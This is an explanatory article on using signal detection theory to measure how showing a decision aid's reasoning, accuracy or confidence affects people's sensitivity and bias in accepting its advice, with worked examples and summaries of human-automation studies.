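# How showing a decision aid's reasoning changes agreement with its advice: measuring sensitivity and response bias

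## Decision aids, shown reasoning and the four possible outcomes

A decision aid is an automated system that recommends a decision, which a person can accept or reject. For example, an operator might have to send one of two uninhabited vehicles, one aerial and one seagoing, to search a stretch of coast. The vehicles differ in arrival time, fuel use and how easily an outsider could spot them, and rain along a route can change any of these. The aid compares the vehicles on these factors and recommends the aerial one as Plan A. The operator can accept Plan A or choose the seagoing vehicle, Plan B. Plan A is usually better, but occasionally the aid has failed to account for the rain and Plan B is better.

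Suppose the screen also shows how the aid arrived at Plan A. The operator might notice that the rain is missing and reject the advice, or might feel reassured by a tidy set of bar charts and accept Plan A more readily than before, whether or not it is the better plan. The same person can react in both ways over a run of missions. Psychologists have built a laboratory task around the choice to accept or reject an aid's advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a version in which the aid recommends the better vehicle on 75% of missions. To measure the two effects separately, psychologists use signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer rather than the other.

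### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Each recommendation is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it. That gives four cells.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection |

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) matched the outcomes to these names in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. In signal detection theory, an observer decides whether a signal is present. Here the "signal" is that the advice is right, so a false alarm means the operator accepted bad advice. Researchers in the same field also use "false alarm" in its everyday sense, for a warning that goes off for no reason.

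Their version of the table has a fifth row, for an operator who overrides wrong advice and then makes a wrong adjustment. That cannot happen with two vehicles, because if Plan A is wrong, Plan B is right. The table would need the fifth row for an aid that chooses among many options.

Each rate is calculated within one row of the table. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice accepted. An operator who accepts 60 of 75 right recommendations and 10 of 25 wrong ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the miss rate and the correct-rejection rate, respectively. The hit and false-alarm rates are therefore enough to describe how the operator responded to right and wrong advice. A third number, the aid's reliability, is the share of cases in which its advice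 is right.

The terms misuse and disuse are older than this table and once had broader meanings. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people use all kinds of automation. They used misuse to mean over-reliance, including failing to monitor the machine at all, and disuse to mean neglect of automation, which they attributed largely to false alarms. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a malfunctioning navigation system until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Research on decision aids has since narrowed both terms to single decisions. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), misuse means accepting incorrect advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

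### Reasoning, accuracy and confidence

"Transparency" is a loose word, and what an operator gets under that name varies a good deal. The usual guide is the model that Chen and colleagues proposed, Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency, or SAT. It sorts what a display can reveal into three levels:

- **Level 1, goals:** what the aid is trying to do and what it proposes. For the coastal search, this is Plan A together with the weight the aid gives to speed, fuel and concealment.
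- **Level 2, rationale:** why it proposes that. The operator sees which vehicle the aid rates better on each count and which conditions it took into account.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes:** what the aid expects to happen if the operator follows the advice, such as the arrival time once the rain has slowed the vehicle, along with the chance of success and any uncertainty in the forecast.

The levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator short of time, who may need only the proposed action and its projected result. Experimenters usually add the levels cumulatively, but they divide them differently. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compares a display at roughly level 1 with one that adds levels 2 and 3 together. Gegoff and colleagues gave everyone levels 1 and 2 and added level 3 for half the participants, but the added information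 was largely the steps in the aid's arithmetic, which might also be classed as level 2 in the SAT model. A finding about "high transparency" therefore concerns the particular displays compared, and interpreting it requires knowing what each one showed.

Showing an aid's reasoning differs from stating its accuracy. A statement such as "This aid is right 75% of the time" is the same on every mission. It may help an operator decide how much to rely on the aid in general, but it gives no reason to accept one piece of advice and reject another.

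Confidence information is the aid's estimate of how likely its current advice is to be right, so it varies from case to case. It might be 90% on one mission and 60% on the next. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that helped them handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence updated as they flew. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice.

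According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), confidence displays report how likely the advice is to be correct, but not what it was based on. An operator who reads "60%" knows to be wary but has nothing to check. If the operator could also see that the aid's chart has no entry for rain, while the map shows rain across the route, they would have found the fault. Some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots apparently dealt with the lack of reasons by following a rule. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that a common strategy was to disagree whenever confidence was low, which led to disuse each time the aid was unsure but right.

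Shown reasoning and confidence figures overlap somewhat, since level 3 of the SAT model includes the likelihood of success, which closely resembles a confidence figure. It still makes sense to separate them, because a probability alone can make people more or less likely to accept the advice without giving them any information about how the aid reached it.

The bar charts in the vehicle task show the calculation that the aid made, including any mistakes. Language models now produce an explanation alongside most answers, but as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the explanation supports the answer and does not necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it. An error in the model's processing may therefore not appear in the text that the user reads.

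### One remedy for two faults

Warning people that an aid often fails should reduce misuse but may increase disuse, and praising the aid does the reverse. Transparency was attractive because it promised to reduce both at once. Chen and colleagues wanted operators to accept accurate advice and override inaccurate advice at high rates, and they said explicitly that they did not expect trust to rise in every case. Seeing more of an unreliable aid's workings ought to make people trust it less.

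Gegoff and colleagues argued that an operator who cannot see an aid's reasoning must rely on its track record, and so tends to doubt a poor aid even when it is right and accept a good aid's advice even when it is wrong. Seeing the reasoning should let the operator judge the present case. Their results supported half of this account. Showing the reasoning removed the additional disuse that came with an aid of 65% reliability, but it did not reduce the misuse that came with one of 90% reliability. They had foreseen this difficulty, because reasoning can expose a mistake only to someone who looks at it, and people look less closely at an aid that is nearly always right.

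The hope persists despite such results. The European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, and in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list transparency, explainability and the communication of uncertainty among the possible prerequisites for effective oversight. They also warn that overseers can fail to detect inaccurate outputs.

### Why agreement and percentage correct mislead

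Agreement with the aid is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor guide to whether people understood the advice. Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer hard two-option questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answer came without links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed more with the wrong answers, with or without an explanation, because the experimenters had picked questions that most people get wrong. With right and wrong answers in equal number, overall agreement rose from about 73% to about 81%, but those two figures alone don't reveal that part of the increase was misuse, that is, agreement with wrong answers. Agreement rose more for right answers, so people may also have become somewhat better at telling right from wrong answers, but comparing raw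 percentage points is not a safe way to find out.

Percentage correct is also an inadequate measure, especially when the aid is usually right, even though it counts wrong recommendations that people reject as well as right ones they accept. The invented figures below are for an aid that gives 75 right recommendations and 25 wrong ones.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
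|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the recommendation only | 60 | 10 | 70% | 75% |
| Sees display X | 70 | 17 | 87% | 78% |
| Sees display Y | 60 | 7 | 67% | 78% |
| Accepts everything unread | 75 | 25 | 100% | 75% |

Displays X and Y both raise correct decisions from 75% to 78%. Display Y helps the operator catch three more of the aid's errors. Display X makes the operator accept more advice, both right and wrong, which improves the total because right advice is three times as common as wrong advice. If the aid were right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would cut correct decisions from 70% to about 63% under display X and raise them to 76% under display Y. The last row shows that an operator who accepts all advice without reading the screen makes as many correct decisions as one who catches 15 of the 25 errors.

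Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that people who follow every suggestion of an accurate system will perform well even though they are only complying. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, show that adhering "blindly" to advice more often can raise expected accuracy even when people are no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

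Percentage correct can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when behaviour changes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI system about as accurate as the people it advised. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct, but did not improve the joint results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines the part of that study in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations improved decisions when the AI system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, which an average over both kinds of case largely hides.

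### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory replaces the single score with two, sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Bias is the person's tendency to accept or reject advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

Sensitivity and bias can be pictured in terms of how sound each recommendation seems to the operator. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but the two overlap, so the operator has to set a threshold and accept whatever clears it. Better sensitivity means that right and wrong advice differ more in how sound they seem. A change in bias means that this difference stays the same and the operator has moved the threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms, as with display X. Display Y reduces false alarms without changing hits, which moving a threshold cannot do.

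A threshold can move while the usual scores stay still. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who received an AI system's recommendation were about as accurate as those who worked alone, and their sensitivity did not differ reliably either. But they needed less evidence before declaring that the theme was there. (The signal in that experiment was the theme and not the rightness of the advice, so the shift is a readiness to answer "present" and not, strictly, a readiness to agree.)

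Bias is a neutral term here. People often lean too far towards rejecting advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in medicine, misinformation and other fields. When an AI system's advice was right and contradicted a person's own judgment, the person adopted it only 34% of the time.

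## Calculating sensitivity and bias from accept and reject decisions

An experimenter can count how often an operator accepts right and wrong advice, but cannot observe how sound each recommendation seemed to the operator or the operator's threshold for accepting it. Signal detection theory models how these two quantities produce the counts, and the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) follow from that model.

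### The equal-variance model

The operator may base an impression of a recommendation on the map, the bar charts, the memory of a similar mission or a hunch. The model represents all of this as a single number, the strength of the evidence that the advice is right. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this number the decision variable and note that in most psychological tasks only the person doing the task has access to it.

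The evidence varies even among missions where the aid is right, because the two vehicles may be closely matched or the operator's attention may wander. The equal-variance model assumes that the evidence values for right and wrong advice form two overlapping normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width, with the curve for right advice centred higher on the scale. The operator's threshold is a cut-off on this scale.

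The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we set the centre of the wrong-advice curve at 0 and make one unit equal to one standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's width. The centre of the right-advice curve is then at d′, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The hit rate H is the share of the right-advice curve above k, where k is the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the wrong-advice curve above k.

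### From rates to d′ and c

The z-transform converts these shares back to positions on the scale. For a given proportion, it gives the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Spreadsheets and statistics packages have a function for it (NORM.S.INV in Excel).

The transform stretches the ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of about 0.25 units, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of about 1.1. Comparing raw percentage points can therefore mislead, because ten points near 100% represent a much larger shift in the underlying evidence, or in the cut-off, than ten points in the middle.

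The wrong-advice curve is centred on 0 and symmetrical, so the share above k equals the share below −k. That gives z(F) = −k. The right-advice curve is centred on d′, so by the same reasoning z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

Bias is the position of the cut-off relative to a neutral point. The neutral point is where the two curves cross, halfway between their centres at d′/2, because evidence of that strength is equally likely to come from right or wrong advice. The distance from there to the cut-off is c = k − d′/2. Replacing k with −z(F) and d′ with z(H) − z(F) gives:

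**c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

A d′ of 0 means the operator accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. Larger values mean better discrimination, with no upper limit. A negative d′ means the operator accepts wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice. This can happen by chance, because someone mixes up the response keys, or because the questions mislead people, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

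A negative c means the cut-off lies below the neutral point, so the operator leans towards accepting, while a positive c means the operator leans towards rejecting. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and Berger and colleagues both use this convention, but some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of the sign of c. As a quick check of the convention used here, c should be negative if an operator accepts more than half of the right advice and more than half of the wrong advice. A c of 0 is neutral but not necessarily best, since an operator whose aid is usually right has good reason to lean towards accepting.

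### An example with 400 recommendations

Suppose an aid makes 400 recommendations, of which 300 are right and 100 are wrong. The table below gives invented results for one operator under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the operator sees only the recommendation. The other two conditions add different displays of the aid's reasoning.

| | Right advice accepted (of 300) | Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | H | F | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
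|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 240 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 72.5% |
| Only bias changes | 264 | 63 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | −0.75 | 75.3% |
| Only sensitivity changes | 258 | 41 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 1.31 | −0.43 | 79.3% |

For the baseline, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0. Their difference gives d′ = 0.84, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives c = −0.42. The operator can tell right advice from wrong to some extent and already leans towards accepting advice.

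In the second row, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.63) is 0.332. The difference is still 0.84, so the two curves are as far apart as before, but c has fallen to −0.75 because the operator has lowered the cut-off by a third of a standard deviation. Correct decisions rise from 290 to 301, because the operator accepts 24 more right recommendations and only 13 more wrong ones. As with display X, accuracy has improved although the operator is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

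Stanislaw and Todorov include the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, along with the proportion correct, among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias. The subtraction is supposed to correct for a general readiness to say yes, but here it leads to the opposite mistake. The difference falls from 30 points in the baseline to 25 in the second row, wrongly suggesting that the operator became worse at judging advice.

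In the third row, the operator accepts more right advice and less wrong advice, and d′ rises to 1.31 while c barely changes. The cut-off has risen from 0 to 0.23 relative to the wrong-advice curve, but the neutral point has risen by about the same amount because the curves are further apart. "Unchanged bias" therefore means that the cut-off is the same distance from the neutral point, although the absolute amount of evidence the operator demands may have changed.

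Standard deviations are hard to picture, so d′ may be easier to understand as accuracy on a different task, in which the operator sees one right and one wrong recommendation side by side and has to pick the right one. If the operator doesn't favour either side, the model predicts that the share of correct picks will equal the proportion of a standard normal curve below d′/√2. That is about 72% for a d′ of 0.84 and 82% for a d′ of 1.31, compared with 50% for guessing.

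### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas give no finite result if an operator accepts all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because z(1) is plus infinity and z(0) is minus infinity. Such a perfect rate usually means that there were too few trials for a mistake to turn up, not that the operator is infallible.

The usual remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n. For the hit rate, n is the number of right recommendations, and for the false-alarm rate, it is the number of wrong ones. The vehicle experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used this rule. Each participant completed 100 missions per display with an aid that was right 75% of the time, so each participant's false-alarm rate for a display was based on about 25 wrong recommendations.

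When n is small, the corrected value depends heavily on n. An operator who rejects every piece of wrong advice gets a corrected z(F) of −1.64 if there were 10 such pieces, −2.05 if there were 25 and −2.58 if there were 100. This alone makes d′ almost a full unit higher for the longest run than for the shortest. A single decision also has a larger effect on d′ when the acceptance rate is close to 0 or 1. With 25 wrong recommendations, accepting one instead of none lowers d′ by about 0.3, while accepting eleven instead of ten lowers it by about 0.1.

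The correction also causes a problem when the aid is usually right, because n is then larger for right advice than for wrong advice. If an operator accepts all 100 recommendations without reading them, 75 right and 25 wrong, the true d′ is 0. The correction changes the two acceptance rates from 1 to 0.993 and 0.98, and the formula then gives a d′ of about 0.42, half the baseline sensitivity in the example above. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers take d′ to be 0 when both rates are 1, but a script that applies the correction automatically won't. If a new display led some people to accept everything, part of that change in bias could then appear as a gain in sensitivity.

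The error can be in the opposite direction for people who have some ability to discriminate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, cut-off and number of trials. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 0.5/n rule gave an average d′ of only 0.56. The true hit rate is then about 99.6%, so most runs contain no rejections of right advice, and the corrected rate is lower than the true one. With 400 trials, the average rose to 0.95. In other conditions the rule overestimated d′, but by less. With a strict cut-off and 100 trials, it gave 3.12 for a true d′ of 3.

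Hautus preferred the log-linear rule, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of right recommendations and to the number of wrong ones, whether or not any rate is extreme. In the simulations this rule was usually less biased and always erred on the low side, so a researcher knows the direction of the error. It hardly affects large samples (the baseline d′ in the example stays at 0.84). But it doesn't fix the result for an operator who accepts everything, who still gets a d′ of about 0.41. Brown and White describe corrections of this kind as arbitrary in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*. Collecting more trials works better than any of these corrections.

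### Pooled and individual values

Researchers can calculate d′ for a group of participants in two ways. They can calculate d′ for each person and average the results, or they can pool everyone's decisions into one hit rate and one false-alarm rate and apply the formula once. The two methods generally give different answers because the z-transform is nonlinear, so averaging rates before transforming them is not equivalent to averaging the transformed rates.

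Suppose one operator accepts 97.7% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, while a second, more suspicious operator accepts 50% of correct advice and 2.3% of wrong advice. Both have a d′ of 2.0, but c is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. Pooling their decisions gives acceptance rates of 73.9% and 26.1%, and a d′ of 1.28, because the difference between their cut-offs has the same effect as noise in the evidence. If a new display then led both operators to adopt the neutral cut-off, their pooled d′ would rise to 2.0 even though neither had become better at judging advice.

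Collecting more data doesn't remove the error caused by averaging rates. Morey, Pratte and Rouder (2008), in *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution*, worked with exact probabilities, as if the experiment were infinitely large. They imagined a memory test in which d′ was 1 for half the words and 3 for the other half. For one cut-off, the averaged rates had z values of 0.64 and −1.0, so the formula gave a d′ of 1.64, although the mean d′ was 2. In a second case, d′ was 2 for every word but the cut-offs differed by two units between two kinds of word, and a line fitted to the averaged data gave an estimate of 1.43.

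Their example concerns differences between items, which remain even if a researcher calculates d′ separately for each person. In the vehicle task, some missions are easy because one factor carries 80% of the weight, and others are hard because two factors tie at 45%. Each participant's d′ combines both kinds, so it is probably somewhat too low. The experimenters gave each display a similar mix of missions, which should make this distortion similar across the displays being compared but cannot remove it.

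Pooling is still useful when each person completes only a few trials, because a pooled rate is seldom exactly 0 or 1. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data*, found by simulation that pooled d′ was less biased than averaged d′ with fairly few trials per person, but more biased with fairly many. The number of trials at which averaging becomes less biased depends on the true d′, the average bias and how much people's cut-offs vary, so there is no universal minimum. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend pooling only people with comparable sensitivity and bias, which is hard to establish when there are too few trials to measure either. Morey and colleagues advocate a hierarchical model, which estimates the differences between people, the differences between items and the noise in each judgment together, without first averaging over any of them.

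### Other measures: β, A′ and B″D

Older studies often report bias as β (beta) instead of c. It is the height of the right-advice curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the wrong-advice curve there:

**β = exp{½[z(F)² − z(H)²]}**

β is based on the same two normal curves as d′ and c, but it expresses bias as how many times likelier the evidence must be if the advice is right than if it is wrong before the operator accepts. A β of 1 is neutral, and values below 1 mean a leaning towards accepting. The natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, so β can change when sensitivity changes, which makes it less useful for separating the two effects. In the 400-trial example, β falls from 0.70 to 0.57 in the row where only sensitivity changed. This looks like a stronger leaning towards accepting, even though c is almost the same.

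A′ and B″D have attracted researchers who would rather not assume normal curves. A′ is a measure of sensitivity. To see what it estimates, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate while moving the cut-off from very strict to very lenient. The points trace a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC, and the area beneath it grows as discrimination improves, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. One pair of rates supplies only one point on the curve. A′ takes the midpoint between the smallest and the largest area that a ROC through that point could enclose, provided the curve never gets steeper as it rises:

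**A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]**, when H is at least as large as F

B″D is a measure of bias that comes from the same geometry. It runs from −1 (always accept) to +1 (always reject):

**B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]**

| | β | A′ | B″D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.60 |
| Only bias changes | 0.53 | 0.74 | −0.85 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 0.57 | 0.82 | −0.62 |

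For these moderate rates, A′ and B″D lead to the same conclusions as d′ and c. However, Macmillan and Creelman (1996) showed in *Triangles in ROC space* that A′ and B″D also rest on assumptions. They sampled 40 articles that cited the papers behind A′ and related measures, 28 of which applied the measures to data. In 25 of these, the stated reason was that the measures were nonparametric or required no assumption about distributions.

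Macmillan and Creelman then worked out which curves each measure implies. B″D always rises and falls with the position of the cut-off between two logistic curves, which are bell-shaped like the normal curve but with slightly heavier tails. When sensitivity is low, A′ also fits logistic curves, but when sensitivity is high, it fits rectangular ones, in which every value within a range is equally likely. A researcher who uses A′ to compare a poor display with a good one is therefore assuming different curves for each.

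Some researchers still describe A′ and B″D as nonparametric, despite criticism of that label. Son and Bolton (2025) did so in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, where they used both measures to score the explanations that accompany film recommendations.

A′ has the practical advantage of usually needing no correction for rates of 0 or 1. Stanislaw and Todorov also cite a suggestion that it may estimate sensitivity better than d′ when the two curves are normal but differ in width. In that case, d′ changes with the cut-off even if the overlap between the curves stays the same, so a change in bias alone can look like a change in sensitivity. Checking whether the widths are equal requires graded confidence ratings, because a single hit rate and false-alarm rate from accept and reject decisions are not enough. B″D is less useful than A′ at extreme rates,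 because it equals −1 for any operator who accepts all the right advice, whether that operator accepts 2% or 90% of the wrong advice.

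## Choosing what counts as the signal

The formulas for d′ and c work for any task with two states and two responses, so a researcher has to decide which state counts as the signal. When a radiologist examines a scan with the help of a decision aid, the signal could be a tumour or correct advice from the aid. The same decisions give a d′ and a c either way. If the signal is a tumour, d′ measures how well the radiologist distinguishes scans with tumours from scans without them, and c measures bias towards or against reporting a tumour. If the signal is correct advice, d′ measures how well the radiologist distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice, and c measures bias towards or against agreeing with the aid.

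### One set of decisions coded in three ways

Research on decision aids uses three codings:

- **Advice coding:** The signal is right advice, and the response is accepting it, as in all the calculations so far.
- **World coding:** The signal is something in the world, such as a tumour, and the response is "present". d′ measures how well the person detects tumours with the aid's help, and c measures a leaning towards answering "present" (negative) or "absent" (positive).
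- **Revision coding:** The person answers once alone and again after seeing the advice. The researcher sets aside the cases where the first answer matched the advice and applies advice coding to the rest, so d′ and c describe how people respond to advice that contradicts them.

Suppose a radiologist examines 400 scans, half of which show a tumour. The radiologist's first answer is right on 70% of them and the aid is right on 80%. Their errors are unrelated, and each is equally accurate on scans with and without a tumour. If the aid agrees with the first answer, the radiologist keeps it. The invented figures below compare a display that gives only the aid's recommendation with one that also gives its reasoning.

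| First answer | Advice | Scans | Advice accepted, recommendation only | Advice accepted, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 224 | 224 | 224 |
| Wrong | Right | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 56 | 14 | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Advice coding uses all four rows, so the hit rate for the plain display is (224 + 48)/320 and the false-alarm rate is (14 + 24)/80. Revision coding uses only the middle two rows. World coding divides the scans by whether they show a tumour. Half the scans in each row do, and so do half the scans on which the radiologist accepted the advice. With the plain display, the radiologist's final answer is "present" for 157 of the 200 scans with a tumour and 43 of the 200 without.

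| Coding | Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommendation only | 0.85 | 0.475 | 1.10 | −0.49 |
| Advice | Reasoning shown | 0.925 | 0.65 | 1.05 | −0.91 |
| World | Recommendation only | 0.785 | 0.215 | 1.58 | 0 |
| World | Reasoning shown | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Revision | Recommendation only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Revision | Reasoning shown | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.34 |

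For the plain display, c is negative, positive or zero depending on the coding. These results are compatible because the radiologist accepts most advice, since most of it matches the first answer, but resists advice that doesn't match, and has no preference for "present" over "absent". Berger and colleagues score only disagreements, which is one reason the people in their datasets look so reluctant to take advice.

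The effect of showing the reasoning also depends on the coding. Under revision coding only bias changes, and under advice coding almost all of the change is in bias. Under world coding, d′ rises because the aid detects tumours better than the radiologist does alone, so agreeing with it more often improves the final answers. The criterion c stays at zero because the aid gives "present" and "absent" equally often, so the extra agreement favours neither answer. A researcher who used only world coding could truthfully report that showing the reasoning improved sensitivity, even though the radiologist had become no better at judging the advice.

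Conversely, a radiologist who becomes more willing to answer "present" will accept more "present" advice and reject more "absent" advice. Under advice coding, these two changes largely cancel in c.

World coding is the natural choice for testing whether patients benefit, but a researcher needs advice or revision coding to test whether showing the aid's reasoning helps people tell right advice from wrong.

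### Right advice or errors as the signal

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for studying people who oversee AI systems. They treat an error in the system's output as the signal and reporting it as the response, which is the reverse of advice coding. A hit in their scheme is a correct rejection in advice coding, so their hit rate equals 1 − F and their false-alarm rate equals 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ stays the same and c changes sign. The radiologist's c of −0.49 would become 0.49, because a bias towards accepting advice is also a bias against reporting errors.

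Berger and colleagues built on this proposal but made correct advice the signal. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models, the signal is a flawed recommendation, so a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject advice. Readers need to check what each study counts as the signal before comparing values of c. Even studies that treat correct advice as the signal can define a hit differently, and Gegoff and colleagues used a stricter definition than simply accepting the advice.

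Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, along with inaccurate ones, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example of a system that selects candidates for job interviews and invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the standard the system's provider set. An overseer might notice the gap and still consider the process fair. That judgment is a miss under the provider's standard, but it would be a correct rejection under a standard that allowed for a difference of one person in groups this small. The overseer's d′ can therefore change with the standard even if the overseer's behavior doesn't.

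### Disclosing an aid's accuracy or bias

The best-known warning that transparency can harm decisions comes from Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), who used world coding in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. They tested 645 people recruited online on a simulated breast-screening task. Each person looked at 200 mammograms, and the experimenters had inserted a cancer into 12 of them. Six groups had an aid that could draw a red box around a suspicious area, and a seventh had no aid. Depending on the group, the aid correctly marked the cancer in 33%, 67% or 83% of the images that contained one. At each level, one group knew this figure in advance and another did not.

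Disclosing the figure lowered d′ and made c more liberal, meaning that people were more inclined to answer "cancer". Both effects were small, explaining about 1% of the variation. Both arose because disclosure increased false alarms without affecting misses. If F rises while H stays the same, d′ and c must both fall.

"Transparency" here meant a statement of the aid's accuracy, such as "the red box will highlight the cancer 83% of the time". No participant saw any reasoning for why the aid had marked one area and not another. The result therefore shows that disclosing accuracy can do harm, but we can't infer from it what happens when an aid shows its reasoning.

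Even the disclosed figure could easily mislead, because it was the aid's own hit rate under world coding and left out the false boxes that all three aids drew on 47 of the 188 healthy images. If an unmarked healthy image counts as right advice, the "33%" aid was right on 145 of the 200 images (72.5%) and the "83%" aid on 151 (75.5%), which is much smaller than the difference between the labels. Only 10 of the 58 boxes drawn by the "83%" aid marked a cancer, but a participant could have taken 83% to be the chance that any given box was right.

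Kunar and colleagues suggest that knowing the aid's accuracy may have led people to trust it too much. But false alarms increased with the 33% and 67% aids and not with the 83% aid, which people seem most likely to trust too much. The researchers also raise the possibility that people who knew the aid was poor used it less. This has some support, because people with the 33% aid made fewer false alarms than the unaided group if they did not know its accuracy, but about as many if they did.

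World coding cannot separate the two explanations, because it counts every "cancer" answer on a healthy image as the same kind of false alarm. Advice coding separates these answers by whether the aid drew a box on the image. If it did, answering "cancer" means accepting wrong advice, which too much trust should make more common. If it didn't, answering "cancer" means rejecting right advice, which too little trust should make more common.

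In a second experiment, researchers told some participants how the aid's errors were divided between false alarms and misses. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to find naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid's d′ was 2.0 and its reliability was 83% throughout, but its bias changed between blocks of trials. At one setting, it gave false alarms on 12% of mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Only one of the two groups knew the setting and its false-alarm rate before each block.

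In the uninformed group, c fell from 1.12 with the more cautious aid to 1.01 with the less cautious one, so people reported mines somewhat more readily when the aid did. In the informed group, the values were 1.12 and 1.09, respectively, and the difference was not reliable. The paper calls this measure β but uses the formula for c. Disclosure did not affect d′, although informed participants trusted the aid more.

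The shift in the uninformed group could have occurred even if people were no more inclined to agree. The aid labeled 45 of 100 images "mine" at the cautious setting and 57 at the other setting. Someone who agreed with it equally often at both would report more mines there, which would lower c under world coding.

Benk and Miller also used world coding, but some of their participants saw an explanation. Compared with working alone, getting a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and getting one with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. The cues could account for part of the difference.

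### One cut-off for each answer the aid can give

Researchers can measure a leaning towards the aid separately from a leaning towards "present" by dividing the cases according to the aid's answer. The contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, uses this idea. It assumes that the aid's answer changes how much evidence people require but not how well they see. In the model, people use a low cut-off for answering "present" after the aid answers "present" and a high one after it answers "absent". According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), using two cut-offs is the best strategy for a person with such an aid.

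In the invented example with the plain display, the aid says "present" on 160 scans with a tumour and 40 without. The radiologist agrees on 136 of the scans with a tumour and 19 of those without, which gives d′ = 1.10 and c = −0.49. The aid says "absent" on 40 scans with a tumour and 160 without. The radiologist answers "present" on 21 of the scans with a tumour and 24 of those without, which again gives d′ = 1.10, but with c = 0.49. World coding gave c = 0 for the same decisions because it combined two equal and opposite biases.

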